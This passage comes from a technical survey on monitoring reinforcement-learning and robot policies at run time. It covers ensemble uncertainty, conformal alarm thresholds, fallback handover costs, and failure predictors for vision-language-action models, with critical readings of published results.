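Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different failure in the world models used by Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method that trains its policy on imagined rollouts. They used the models to predict 50 steps ahead in four simulated tasks, then ran the same actions in the simulator. The errors in predicted body position grew, but disagreement among five predictors did not grow with them. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states.

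Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor* effect, in which imagined rollouts drift towards situations that were common in training, regardless of what would really happen. The predictors agree in those situations. The model also overestimates rewards, because a trained agent's common situations tend to be good ones. The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots, which they treat as observations rather than proof. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so some of the later fall in disagreement could be regression to the mean. That would not explain the results from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low while errors grew. In Khan and Šiljak's model, by contrast, disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, but it ranked the errors poorly.

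Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors built on the same kind of fixed image features as Khan and Šiljak's. Disagreement among the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with errors in the predicted features when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027, with an interval that included zero, when the actions were random. Testing only with the policy's actions would not have revealed this drop.

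Vakalis also tried weighting disagreement and distance from the training data equally. This ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone for the original models, but worse for two other types of world model (0.756 against 0.776, and 0.388 against 0.417). Although all of these tests used one simulated running task, they show that a combined signal needs a new test before an engineer uses it on another model.

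### Can an ensemble tell which policy is better?

A test can also compare policies directly. Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, built a benchmark in which each question consists of two policies, a starting state for each, and a number of steps. Using only recorded data, a learner has to predict which policy would collect more reward and give its confidence in that prediction.

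The benchmark covers four mazes and three simulated walking or running robots. For each one, Koul and colleagues trained policies of varying quality and chose four. They collected starting states by running random policies, trained policies and mixtures of both, so many states were far from the usual starting points. They generated 2,000 questions for each horizon from 10 to 50 steps and found the answers by simulation. They then dropped questions where the two values differed by less than 10 and kept 1,500 of the rest. This removes ambiguous answers, but also the close comparisons where confidence would be most useful.

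Their standard method trains 100 dynamics models on the recorded data. Each model simulates both policies, and the method returns the majority answer. Its confidence is the share of models in the majority, rescaled so that an even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 1. They summarise the results with the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Robot | Wrong answers, 10 steps | Area | Wrong answers, 50 steps | Area |
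|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 19.1% | 0.077 | 42.8% | 0.277 |
| Hopper | 4.8% | 0.017 | 33.4% | 0.196 |
| Walker2d | 3.3% | 0.011 | 25.9% | 0.131 |

These areas need care because a useless score can have an area below the error rate. Every figure in the table looks good compared with the error rate, which is the area a random score should have. But Koul and colleagues draw each curve in a straight line from zero risk at zero coverage to the first point that the score can produce. A score with the same confidence for every question has only one such point, at full coverage, so its area is half the error rate. On average, no uninformative score can do better.

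At 10 steps, all three areas are below half the error rate, so the ensemble's confidence helped identify wrong answers. At 50 steps, none is below half the error rate, and the area alone is not enough to tell whether confidence helped. The answers were also much worse at 50 steps, with HalfCheetah's close to chance. Model errors build up over longer simulations, and models trained on the same data can make the same errors.

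The same issue affects one of the paper's comparisons. A score based on confidence intervals had smaller areas than the majority share on HalfCheetah and Hopper, which Koul and colleagues take as evidence in its favour. But its areas of 0.191 and 0.135 are close to half its error rates of 37.3% and 26.9%, and it produced very few distinct levels of coverage, so it was probably giving nearly every question the same confidence. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 100 models, or adding randomized priors, changed the error rates by less than one percentage point.

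### What a test can establish without an optimum

None of these tests requires the best possible policy. A signal that correlates with the remaining return shows where the current policy will do badly, but not whether another policy could do better there. A signal that correlates with the gap in return between the current policy and a reference policy shows where switching to the reference policy would help.

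An engineer can also put a lower bound on performance when the signal is low. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for such bounds. For *N* independent outcomes between 0 and 1 with average $\hat\mu$, the true average is, with confidence 1 − δ, at least

$$\hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Suppose the robot completes 1,000 test deliveries in which the signal never crosses the threshold, and 950 arrive on time. With 95% confidence, the true success rate for such deliveries is at least 91%. This bound holds only if the engineer chose the threshold using other deliveries, and only for the mix of conditions in the test. If a tenth of the test deliveries were on icy paths and half of next month's are, the bound no longer applies, even if the signal works as before.

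## Setting an alarm threshold and handing over control

Once a signal has passed its tests, an engineer has to decide which of its values should interrupt the policy and what should control the robot afterwards. The two decisions depend on each other, because an alarm is useful only if whatever takes over does better than the policy would have.

### From a signal to an alarm

The simplest alarm goes off whenever the signal crosses a threshold, but on a long rollout this produces too many false alarms. Suppose the delivery robot's uncertainty exceeds the threshold at 5% of normal steps, independently at each step. Over 300 steps, at least one false alarm is practically certain. If the alarm requires three consecutive steps above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm during the whole delivery falls to about 3.5%.

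Real signals are rarely independent from step to step. If high values usually come in runs of five, requiring three in a row prevents very few false alarms. Averaging the signal over recent steps also reduces noise, but both methods delay the alarm. If the signal jumps from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.55, a ten-step average rises above the threshold on the sixth step after the jump, and an alarm that also requires three averages in a row above the threshold goes off on the eighth.

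The choice of window statistic matters too. In their video-streaming study, discussed below, Rotman and colleagues used the variance of ensemble disagreement over the last five steps rather than its average. This variance is high while disagreement is changing but zero if disagreement has settled at a high level, so the alarm can miss a robot that has been lost for some time.

### A threshold from successful rollouts

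*Split conformal prediction* uses recorded rollouts to set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Unlike the Breakout novelty metric described earlier, it doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution. For a run-time alarm, it works as follows:

1. Collect *n* successful rollouts that played no part in training or tuning the signal.
2. Record the highest score in each one.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and set the threshold to the *k*-th smallest of these highest scores, where

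$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 19 rollouts and a target of 5%, *k* is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest and causing a false alarm. With 18 rollouts, *k* is still 19, so there are too few scores to set a threshold for this target. With 99 rollouts, the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

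The method uses the highest score in each rollout because a single score above the threshold sets off the alarm. For an alarm that needs three such scores in a row, the engineer can first replace each score with the lowest of the latest three. The new score is above the threshold exactly when all three original scores are, so the rest of the calculation stays the same.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over the sets of 19 rollouts that the engineer might have collected. With any particular set, the true rate has a 13.5% chance ($0.9^{19}$) of being above 10%. With 199 rollouts, that chance is below 1%. The method also doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect failures. A signal made of random numbers would meet the 5% target and detect about 5% of failures, if failed rollouts were as long as successful ones.

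The argument depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the recorded rollouts and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. A changed environment breaks this assumption. If ice raises the robot's uncertainty on every delivery, including successful ones, the new rollout's highest score will usually rank near the top, and the false-alarm rate will be well above 5%. If the change lowers the signal, as the slippery floor lowered ensemble disagreement in the previous section, false alarms will stay rare but the alarm will miss more failures. Retraining the policy or calibrating only on easy routes also breaks exchangeability.

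Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, measured how much such a change can matter. They use the same quantile to decide whether to deploy a whole policy, with a conventional controller as the fallback. Their policies control a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant, and a policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the specified operating scenarios. A neural network estimates the probability $\hat p$ that a policy is unsafe. For each of 500 calibration policies, they compare this estimate with the correct label *y*, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe:

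$$s = \max(0,\; y - \hat p)$$

They take the conformal quantile *q* of these scores with α = 0.1 and deploy a new policy only if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$. An unsafe policy that passes this test must have a score of at least 0.95, which is far above *q*. A new policy's score exceeds *q* with probability at most 10%, so they deploy an unsafe policy at most 10% of the time.

In the experiments, 4.4% of the policies that the new gate deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for an ensemble-based gate. The new gate also reached a definite decision for more policies (88.6% against 79.8%). With both gates adjusted to decide on 85% of policies, the unsafe rates were 4.8% for the new gate and 8.2% for the ensemble-based one. The new gate's unsafe rate rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when operating conditions differed from the specified ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Recalibrating on recent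 data reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%.

The 10% guarantee applies to the share of *all* policies that are both deployed and unsafe. If the gate deployed only a fifth of the policies it examined, half of the deployed policies could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The comparison also covers only decisions made before deployment, so it doesn't show how well ensemble disagreement works as an alarm during a rollout.

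### Rare failures and the cost of an alarm

Suppose 2% of 1,000 deliveries would fail, and an alarm detects 80% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. It catches 16 of the 20 failures and raises 49 false alarms among the 980 successes, so only about a quarter of the 65 alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.6% while the detection rate stayed at 80%.

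Whether a quarter is good enough depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the policy fails after an alarm, *q* the probability that the fallback fails from the same state, *F* the cost of a failure and *c* the cost of a handover. Handing over is worthwhile if

$$pF > qF + c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p - q > \frac{c}{F}$$

In the example, *p* is 16/65. If the fallback fails 5% of the time, the 65 handovers replace 16 failures with about three. This prevents roughly 13 failures, so handing over saves money if a failure costs more than about five handovers. A lost package might easily cost 100 times as much as a call to an operator, while a late one might cost only twice as much. If the fallback fails 30% of the time, the handovers increase the number of failures from 16 to about 20 (65 × 0.3).

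An average over all alarms can hide a threshold that is too low. Suppose lowering the threshold adds 40 alarms, of which two are correct. These extra alarms have a *p* of 0.05, the same as the fallback's failure rate, so they add 40 handovers without reducing the expected number of failures. Yet the average *p* − *q* over all 105 alarms would still exceed *c*/*F* if *c*/*F* were small enough. The best threshold is the one at which *p* − *q* equals *c*/*F* for states at the threshold. To find it, the engineer must convert a disagreement or novelty score into a probability and estimate the failure rate near the threshold.

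### Handing a video player to a simple rule

Rotman and colleagues tested a complete system, from signal to handover, on video streaming. The policy, Pensieve, chooses the quality of each four-second piece of video that a player downloads. Higher-quality pieces take longer to download, and the video freezes if the player runs out of downloaded pieces. The reward is the total bitrate minus penalties for freezing and for changes in quality. The fallback is a simple rule that chooses the quality based on how much video is in the player's buffer.

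They used six kinds of network. Two came from recordings of real mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. For the other four, they drew the speeds at random from two gamma distributions, a logistic distribution and an exponential distribution. They trained Pensieve on each network and tested it on all six, which gives six matched pairs of training and test networks and 30 mismatched pairs.

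The first of three alarms detected novelty with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data. Its inputs were the mean and standard deviation of recent download speeds, taken over five steps for the real networks and 30 for the artificial ones. It handed over control after three consecutive steps outside the boundary. The other two alarms measured disagreement, one among five policies and the other among five value functions.

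To compare the alarms fairly, Rotman and colleagues fixed the novelty alarm's settings, then adjusted the ensemble alarms until all three systems earned the same reward on the training network. Every alarm therefore reduced performance equally in familiar conditions, so the researchers could compare how much protection each gave in unfamiliar ones.

| Training and test networks | Result |
|---|---|
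| The same (6 pairs) | Pensieve alone did best, the buffer rule did worst, and the three systems with alarms came in between. |
| Trained on Belgian 4G or one gamma network, tested on the other five (10 pairs) | The buffer rule beat Pensieve alone in all but one pair. Pensieve sometimes did much worse than choosing at random. |
| Different (all 30 pairs) | Each alarm improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. |

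For the mismatched pairs, the researchers rescaled the results so that choosing at random scored 0 and the buffer rule scored 1. The novelty alarm had the highest average, and its worst result was the least bad. The value ensemble had the highest single result, which they attribute to its leaving Pensieve in control on unfamiliar networks when the value functions agreed. The policy ensemble had the best median by a slight margin, but its average was below 0, so it must have done extremely badly on a few pairs.

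The alarm rule may have contributed to this, because it discards the two outputs furthest from the average, which hides a three-to-two split among five policies. A test that kept all five outputs would show how much discarding two of them mattered.

The novelty alarm was also by far the fastest to train, taking less than eight seconds while the ensembles took many hours. This is a strong result for a simple method, but in this task a few statistics of download speed describe most of what can change. A robot's camera images would be much harder to summarise.

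### Stopping before an intersection

Another fallback is to brake. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a simulated 16-metre truck to drive on a three-lane highway. They used ten value networks, kept diverse by randomized priors (fixed random networks). For each action, they divided the standard deviation of the ten value estimates by their mean, a ratio called the *coefficient of variation*. The truck takes the action with the highest mean value among those whose ratio is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes hard.

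This rule lets the policy use its second choice if its first choice is too uncertain, so the fallback takes over less often. In situations unlike those in its training, the truck chose safe actions, while an agent with a single value network caused collisions.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) applied the same rule to crossing traffic. In familiar conditions, the ratio for the chosen action averaged about 0.04 and its 99th percentile was 0.15, so they set the threshold at 0.2. The vehicle made four decisions per second, so a threshold at the 99th percentile would have rejected the chosen action about once every 25 seconds. The fallback was to give way, with up to twice the normal braking. This prevented all collisions in familiar conditions and most in unfamiliar ones.

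One weakness of the coefficient of variation is that it depends on the average value as well as the disagreement. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the ratio is about 0.06 when the average is 0.8 and 0.5 when the average is 0.1. A negative average makes the ratio negative, so it can't exceed a positive alarm threshold unless the engineer takes the absolute value.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, used variances instead, with a separate threshold for each kind of uncertainty. Each of ten networks predicts the whole distribution of returns through its quantiles, where the τ-quantile is the value that the return falls below with probability τ. The truck follows its policy only if

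$$\mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\bar Z_\tau(s,a)\big] < \sigma_a^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}_k\big[Q_k(s,a)\big] < \sigma_e^2$$

Here $\bar Z_\tau$ is the τ-quantile averaged over the ten networks, and $Q_k$ is the average return that network *k* predicts. The variance of $\bar Z_\tau$ measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of $Q_k$ measures epistemic uncertainty.

The task was to drive a 12-metre truck across a busy road where obstacles hid some of the approaching cars. Each second, the truck could stop, keep its speed or go. The reward was 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. To make mistakes more visible, Hoel and colleagues had the cars ignore the truck. The table shows averages over five trained agents, each tested in the same 1,000 episodes.

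| Agent | $\sigma_a$ | $\sigma_e$ | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single value network | – | – | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | No limit | No limit | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| | 3.0 | No limit | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| | 2.0 | No limit | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| | 1.5 | No limit | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| | 1.0 | No limit | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Most of the improvement over the single network came from training, before any alarm was added. Tightening the aleatoric threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 removed the remaining collisions but added 24 seconds to the average crossing. Adding an epistemic threshold also removed them, and added less than two seconds. This suggests that the last few collisions happened in situations that were rare in training, where the networks disagreed. However, the difference is only about three collisions in 1,000 episodes, and an agent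 with a true collision rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a collision.

An engineer can use the reward scale to convert the aleatoric threshold into a collision risk. If a crossing ends at either 10 or −10 and the chance of a collision is *p*, the variance of the return is 400*p*(1 − *p*), ignoring discounting. A threshold of $\sigma_a$ = 2 therefore corresponds to a collision risk of about 1%, and $\sigma_a$ = 1 to about 0.25%. But the variance is just as low when a collision is almost certain, so the engineer should also check the average forecast.

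An alternative is to train the agent to be cautious by maximising the average of its worst outcomes. Hoel and colleagues tried this with a single network that predicts return distributions. When trained on the worst 10% of outcomes, it had a 0.2% collision rate and took 45.0 seconds to cross. The same kind of network with ordinary training and an alarm at $\sigma_a$ = 2 had the same collision rate but took 39.2 seconds. An engineer can also change the alarm's threshold without retraining the agent.

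To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers gradually raised the cars' top speed from the 15 m/s used in training to 25 m/s. Collisions increased significantly without an epistemic threshold and stayed close to zero with a strict one. With the strict threshold, however, the truck more often waited at the intersection until the episode timed out.

The truck's fallback was to stop if it could still do so before the intersection. Otherwise the policy kept control, because a truck that stops in the path of crossing cars may cause a collision. With braking limited to 3 m/s², the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s, so even an accurate alarm is too late if it goes off 30 metres from the stop line.

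All of these tests took place in simulation. The thesis *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, 2021) brings the studies together. In it, Hoel leaves open whether a learning-based method can guarantee safety and assumes that a separate safety layer always monitors the agent's decisions.

### Using the policy only where it beats the planner

Even when a policy's uncertainty is high, the fallback may do no better. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy with its fallback directly. A simulated car has to turn left across traffic at a junction without traffic lights. The fallback is a planner that generates seven possible paths, rejects those likely to cause a collision and picks the best of the rest. The learned policy chooses from the same seven paths,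 and both can also brake.

Ten value networks, each trained on a different random part of the data, estimate the value of the policy's action and of the planner's. The car takes the policy's action only if it passes three tests:

- Its average value over the ten networks is at least as high as that of the planner's action.
- The share of networks that give it a higher value is above a threshold.
- Both actions have had enough training in similar states.

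The value networks estimate what happens if the car takes an action once and then follows the planner, so the comparison concerns a single step. If the estimates were exact, taking the better action in every state would never do worse on average than following the planner throughout. Learned estimates do not guarantee this, and all ten networks can prefer the wrong action if they share an error.

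Zhou and colleagues saved the system at many stages of training and tested each version in 1,000 attempts. The combined system's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% and exceeded the planner's at every stage. The learned policy they trained for comparison didn't overtake the planner until about 120,000 training steps. The threshold on the share of networks had little effect below about 0.4, because the other tests already limited the policy. Above 0.4, the car used the policy less and its success rate fell. Requiring too much training in similar states also reduced performance.

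In one example, the policy chose to continue across the junction, but that action had not been trained in similar states and the networks' estimates varied widely. The planner braked almost to a standstill, which avoided a possible collision with a turning car. Less than half a second later, the policy passed the tests again and completed the turn. The tests run at every step, so they determine when the policy regains control as well as when it loses it. An alarm that switches permanently to the fallback would have left the planner in control for the rest of the turn.

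### What takes over

| Fallback | Where it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Decisions that can't wait, in states the rule was designed for | It gives up what the policy does better. |
| Planner | States missing from training, if the planner's model is accurate there | It takes time and inherits errors in the model. |
| Person | Situations that the designers did not foresee | People are expensive and need time to understand what is happening. |
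| Stopping | Places where standing still is safe | The task doesn't get done, and stopping can itself be dangerous. |

The delivery robot might use all of these. It could stop in an empty corridor, call a person when it reaches a locked door, and use a route planner when a fallen tree blocks its usual path. At a crosswalk, it could stop before entering the road, but once in the road it needs a rule for reaching the nearest sidewalk.

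The fallback has to perform better than the policy from the state in which it takes over, and a better average doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a route planner makes 90% of its deliveries on time when it controls the robot from the start, and the policy makes 80%. The alarm mostly goes off in a loading area that the policy uses as a shortcut and that is missing from the planner's map. From there, the policy delivers on time 40% of the time and the planner 20%. Handing over there halves the chance of an on-time delivery, even though the planner is better on average and the alarm correctly identifies states with a high risk of failure.

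To find out whether this is happening, an engineer can save the states in which the alarm goes off and run both controllers from each of them many times. The test should include the time a real handover takes. If a person needs 30 steps to respond and the robot keeps moving, the person takes over in the state reached 30 steps after the alarm. An early alarm is more useful than a late one with the same accuracy because it leaves the fallback more options.

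The fallback can be unreliable even when it is an established method. In Jang and colleagues' comparison, a conventional controller designed to tolerate disturbances had an unsafe-deployment rate of 11.2%, compared with 4.4% for their certified policies. Their fallback is a more cautious version of this controller, so declining to deploy a learned policy is not necessarily safe.

### Learning when to call a planner

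An engineer can also train a second policy to decide when to hand over. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) did this for agents that have to reach a goal as quickly as possible. At each decision, the second policy can let a fast policy take one step or call a planner for a short, medium or long sequence of steps. Each step takes one unit of time to carry out, and planning adds half a unit per step. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, and it saves time if the fast policy would need more than 15 steps to make the same progress.

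The second policy's inputs are an uncertainty score from an ensemble of four networks, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and the recent history of all three. It was trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, half of which were familiar to the fast policy. The table shows the average return, which is the negative of the total time, so numbers closer to zero are better. The last column shows the average return when the second policy is trained without the uncertainty score.

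| Task | Learned handover | Fast policy only | Best fixed plan length | Learned, without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | −73.9 |
| Key and door | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | −27.9 |
| Robot arm | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | −16.1 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | −25.0 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −41.2 |

Learned handover beat every fixed strategy on all five tasks. Without the uncertainty score, it beat the best fixed plan length only on the robot arm. This is good evidence that ensemble uncertainty can improve handover decisions, with the benefit measured in performance rather than detection rates. History mattered even more than the uncertainty score on the box-pushing task, where removing history lowered the return to −110.7. Several high uncertainty readings with no progress towards the goal suggest that the fast policy is stuck,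 while a single one may be noise.

The learned rule also called the planner less often when the penalty for planning increased, even in some unfamiliar states where the fast policy was slow. When Labiosa and Hanna added random errors to the agent's movements, the share of decisions given to the fast policy rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly replacing long plans. The agent carries out each plan to the end without checking it, so errors build up over long plans.

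The experiment favoured handover in several ways. The planner had a perfect model of the environment, and nothing else moved while it planned. The fast policy had learned by imitating the planner rather than by reinforcement learning. Most importantly, the second policy could practise on the unfamiliar tasks, so it learned what a high uncertainty score meant there.

### Learning to yield without practice

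*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case in which such practice is impossible. A "novice" policy has mastered its training tasks but meets different ones in use, where an expert can take control for any number of steps. The rule that decides who acts must be developed beforehand, without access to the expert or the new tasks. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench, covers 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot manipulation.

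Each step under expert control carries a penalty equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, the average is 0.1, and with α = 0.4 the penalty is 0.04 per step. An expert who controls the whole task then scores 10 − 4 = 6 points. With α = 1, the score is about zero. Danesh and colleagues test each rule at several values of α and combine the results, because different users will value an expert's time differently.

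To choose a threshold without the expert, the researchers simulate the handover problem. They train a weakened novice on only a few of the training tasks and have the real novice act as the expert on the full set. They then try thresholds at every tenth percentile of the confidence score and keep the one that works best. The simulation is useful only if the weakened novice struggles about as much as the real one will, so the engineer needs a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't get a close enough match.

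In a comparison of 23 methods, none was best in more than three of the 19 environments. The methods included several confidence scores based on the novice's action probabilities, and a novelty detector, which did significantly worse than those scores in ten environments. Calling the expert at random, with only the probability tuned, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Any test of an alarm should therefore include random handovers at the same rate as the alarm's. Otherwise, an engineer may credit the signal with an improvement that comes from having an expert in control some of the time.

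When Danesh and colleagues replaced the simulated tuning with tuning on the real test conditions, most results hardly improved, so the thresholds themselves were not the main problem. They then trained a neural network, with access to the expert and the test tasks, to decide when to hand over control. This substantially improved results in ten environments, which suggests that a single score with a single threshold was too simple a rule. The network usually did better when it received observations of the environment directly than when it received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities.

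An engineer can train that network only once the robot is in use and handovers start to produce data. The engineer could begin with a conformal threshold and a cautious fallback, record how both controllers perform after alarms, and train a handover rule on the results. To learn how the policy performs after an alarm, the engineer must sometimes leave it in control, either in a simulator or where a failure would do little harm.

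## Monitoring robot policies and language-model agents

Most of the policies discussed so far were small enough to train several times. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, can have billions of weights, as can the language model in an agent that searches for information or shops on a website. Training five such networks just to measure their disagreement usually takes too much computation. Feedback is also scarce. For example, a robot that has to put a lid on a pot gets no reward for reaching towards the lid, and nobody can label the attempt a success until it ends. Monitors for these policies therefore use the network's internal features, small changes to its weights, or a predictor trained on finished rollouts.

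The robot policies in this section all learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they have no critic. The language models learned by reinforcement learning. Most of the robot methods need only rollouts and their outcomes, so an engineer could also apply them to a robot policy trained by reinforcement learning, but these studies don't test that.

### Failure predictors that use internal features

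Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained one failure predictor for many tasks. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy on several tasks and label each rollout as a success or a failure.
2. At each step, save the output of the policy's last hidden layer, just before the network turns it into an action.
3. Train a small network on these features to output a failure score, using the rollout's label at every step. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Another is recurrent.
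4. Set an alarm threshold for each time step from successful rollouts, using a conformal method.

They tested the predictor on three imitation-learned policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, and held out some tasks to see whether it worked on tasks not used in its training. They held out three of the ten long simulated tasks in LIBERO-10. Successful LIBERO rollouts end early, so they cut every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one to remove the effect of elapsed time. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator.

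| Failure score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed step scores | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Distance from features of successful and failed rollouts | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Random network distillation | 0.746 | 0.660 |

The trained predictor was hardly better than measuring distances between features on seen tasks, but it was about four points better on unseen tasks. It added less than a millisecond per decision, whereas sampling ten actions made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

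The results were much weaker on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, where no method had an AUROC above 0.64 on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that the failures there were too varied to share a recognisable pattern. But in simulation, failed rollouts of different tasks often produced similar features. Gu and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on seen tasks, and the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks was above its target on three of the five benchmarks.

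Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object to the labels in the third step. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly but then misses the bowl, SAFE labels the good grasp as a failure too. Their alternative, also for imitation-learned policies, trains the predictor so that the highest score in a failed rollout exceeds the highest score in a successful one. A second objective trains it so that, in a failed rollout, the average score is higher after the sharpest rise than before it. The method improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 points over the strongest predictor of SAFE's type, and its alarms came close to the moment when human annotators marked the failure.

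SAFE's labels are suitable for training a score to forecast failure, but not to detect mistakes as they happen. Suppose half of all rollouts fail, and nothing distinguishes them from the successful ones during the first 100 steps. With SAFE's labels and a cross-entropy loss, the ideal score in those steps is 0.5, which is the correct probability of failure. A mistake detector's score should stay near zero until the robot misses the bowl. Park and colleagues' training method suits mistake detection, but the scores it produces are not probabilities of failure.

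### Adding changed conditions to the training data

A failure predictor may not work when the lighting, the objects or the wording of the instruction changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) extended SAFE's data by placing extra objects in the scene or paraphrasing the instruction, then rerunning the imitation-learned policy. They used the new rollouts both to train the predictor and to set its thresholds. Combining visual and language changes worked better than using either alone.

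They report F1 scores averaged over nine alarm settings. Their "ROC-AUC" also comes from this limited range of settings, and an alarm that always goes off scores 0 on it, so it isn't comparable with the AUROCs elsewhere in this section.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
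| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The extra data helped in all four cases. However, on the real robot with π0, both predictors had a much lower F1 than an alarm that always goes off. Such an alarm is useless in practice, but its F1 is high when more than half of the rollouts fail. The comparison implies that the predictors missed many failures at some of the nine settings. Rajaprakash and colleagues also warn that performance may still degrade under changes unlike those they added.

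### Learning success forecasts from one step to the next

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, kept SAFE's features and changed how the predictor learns. Their measure of quality is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0. The forecast that minimises it at any step is the probability of success given everything observed so far. If the only reward is 1 for success, that is the policy's value function, so an engineer can learn it with the temporal-difference method used for return predictors. The forecast *f* has the outcome *y* as its target at the last step *T*, and an older copy of the network supplies the targets for earlier steps:

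$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t) - f^{\text{old}}(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T) - y\big)^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step *t*. The table compares SAFE's recurrent predictor with the same network trained this way, both tested on unseen tasks. As before, the policies learned by imitation.

| Policy and robot | Brier, SAFE | Brier, temporal-difference | AUROC, SAFE | AUROC, temporal-difference |
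|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.690 | 0.651 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.681 | 0.643 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.650 | 0.829 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.567 | 0.684 |

The Brier score improved in five of the six cases, but the AUROC improved in only three, and one of those gains was tiny. The Brier scores for LIBERO are also harder to interpret, because they are computed at the same fraction of each rollout's length. Halfway through a failed rollout, the robot has usually been running longer than halfway through a successful one, so a recurrent network can lower its Brier score by counting steps. On the two real arms, all rollouts of a task have the same length, so the improvement there is more convincing. Half of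 the Franka rollouts succeeded, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25. SAFE's predictor scored worse than that, and the new one scored better.

Whether temporal-difference training helped also depended on the type of network. With a predictor that sees only the current step, it gave a lower AUROC on unseen tasks than cross-entropy training in all six cases. With a recurrent predictor that receives only the policy's action probabilities, it gave a higher AUROC in all five cases where those probabilities were available, for example 0.702 instead of 0.544 for UniVLA. This recurrent predictor is useful when a company provides access to a model's outputs but not its internal features. The action probabilities alone, without a trained predictor, mostly gave AUROCs close to 0.5.

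The forecast can also help choose actions. In simulation, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten actions from OpenVLA at each step, simulated each one a step ahead and executed the one with the best forecast. This raised the success rate on three unseen tasks to 55%, about 13 percentage points above the ordinary policy. The method required a simulator at run time.

A predictor that works on new tasks may still fail on a new robot. The OpenVLA predictor trained in LIBERO had an AUROC of 0.54 on the real WidowX arm. Its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

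### Disagreement without five separate networks

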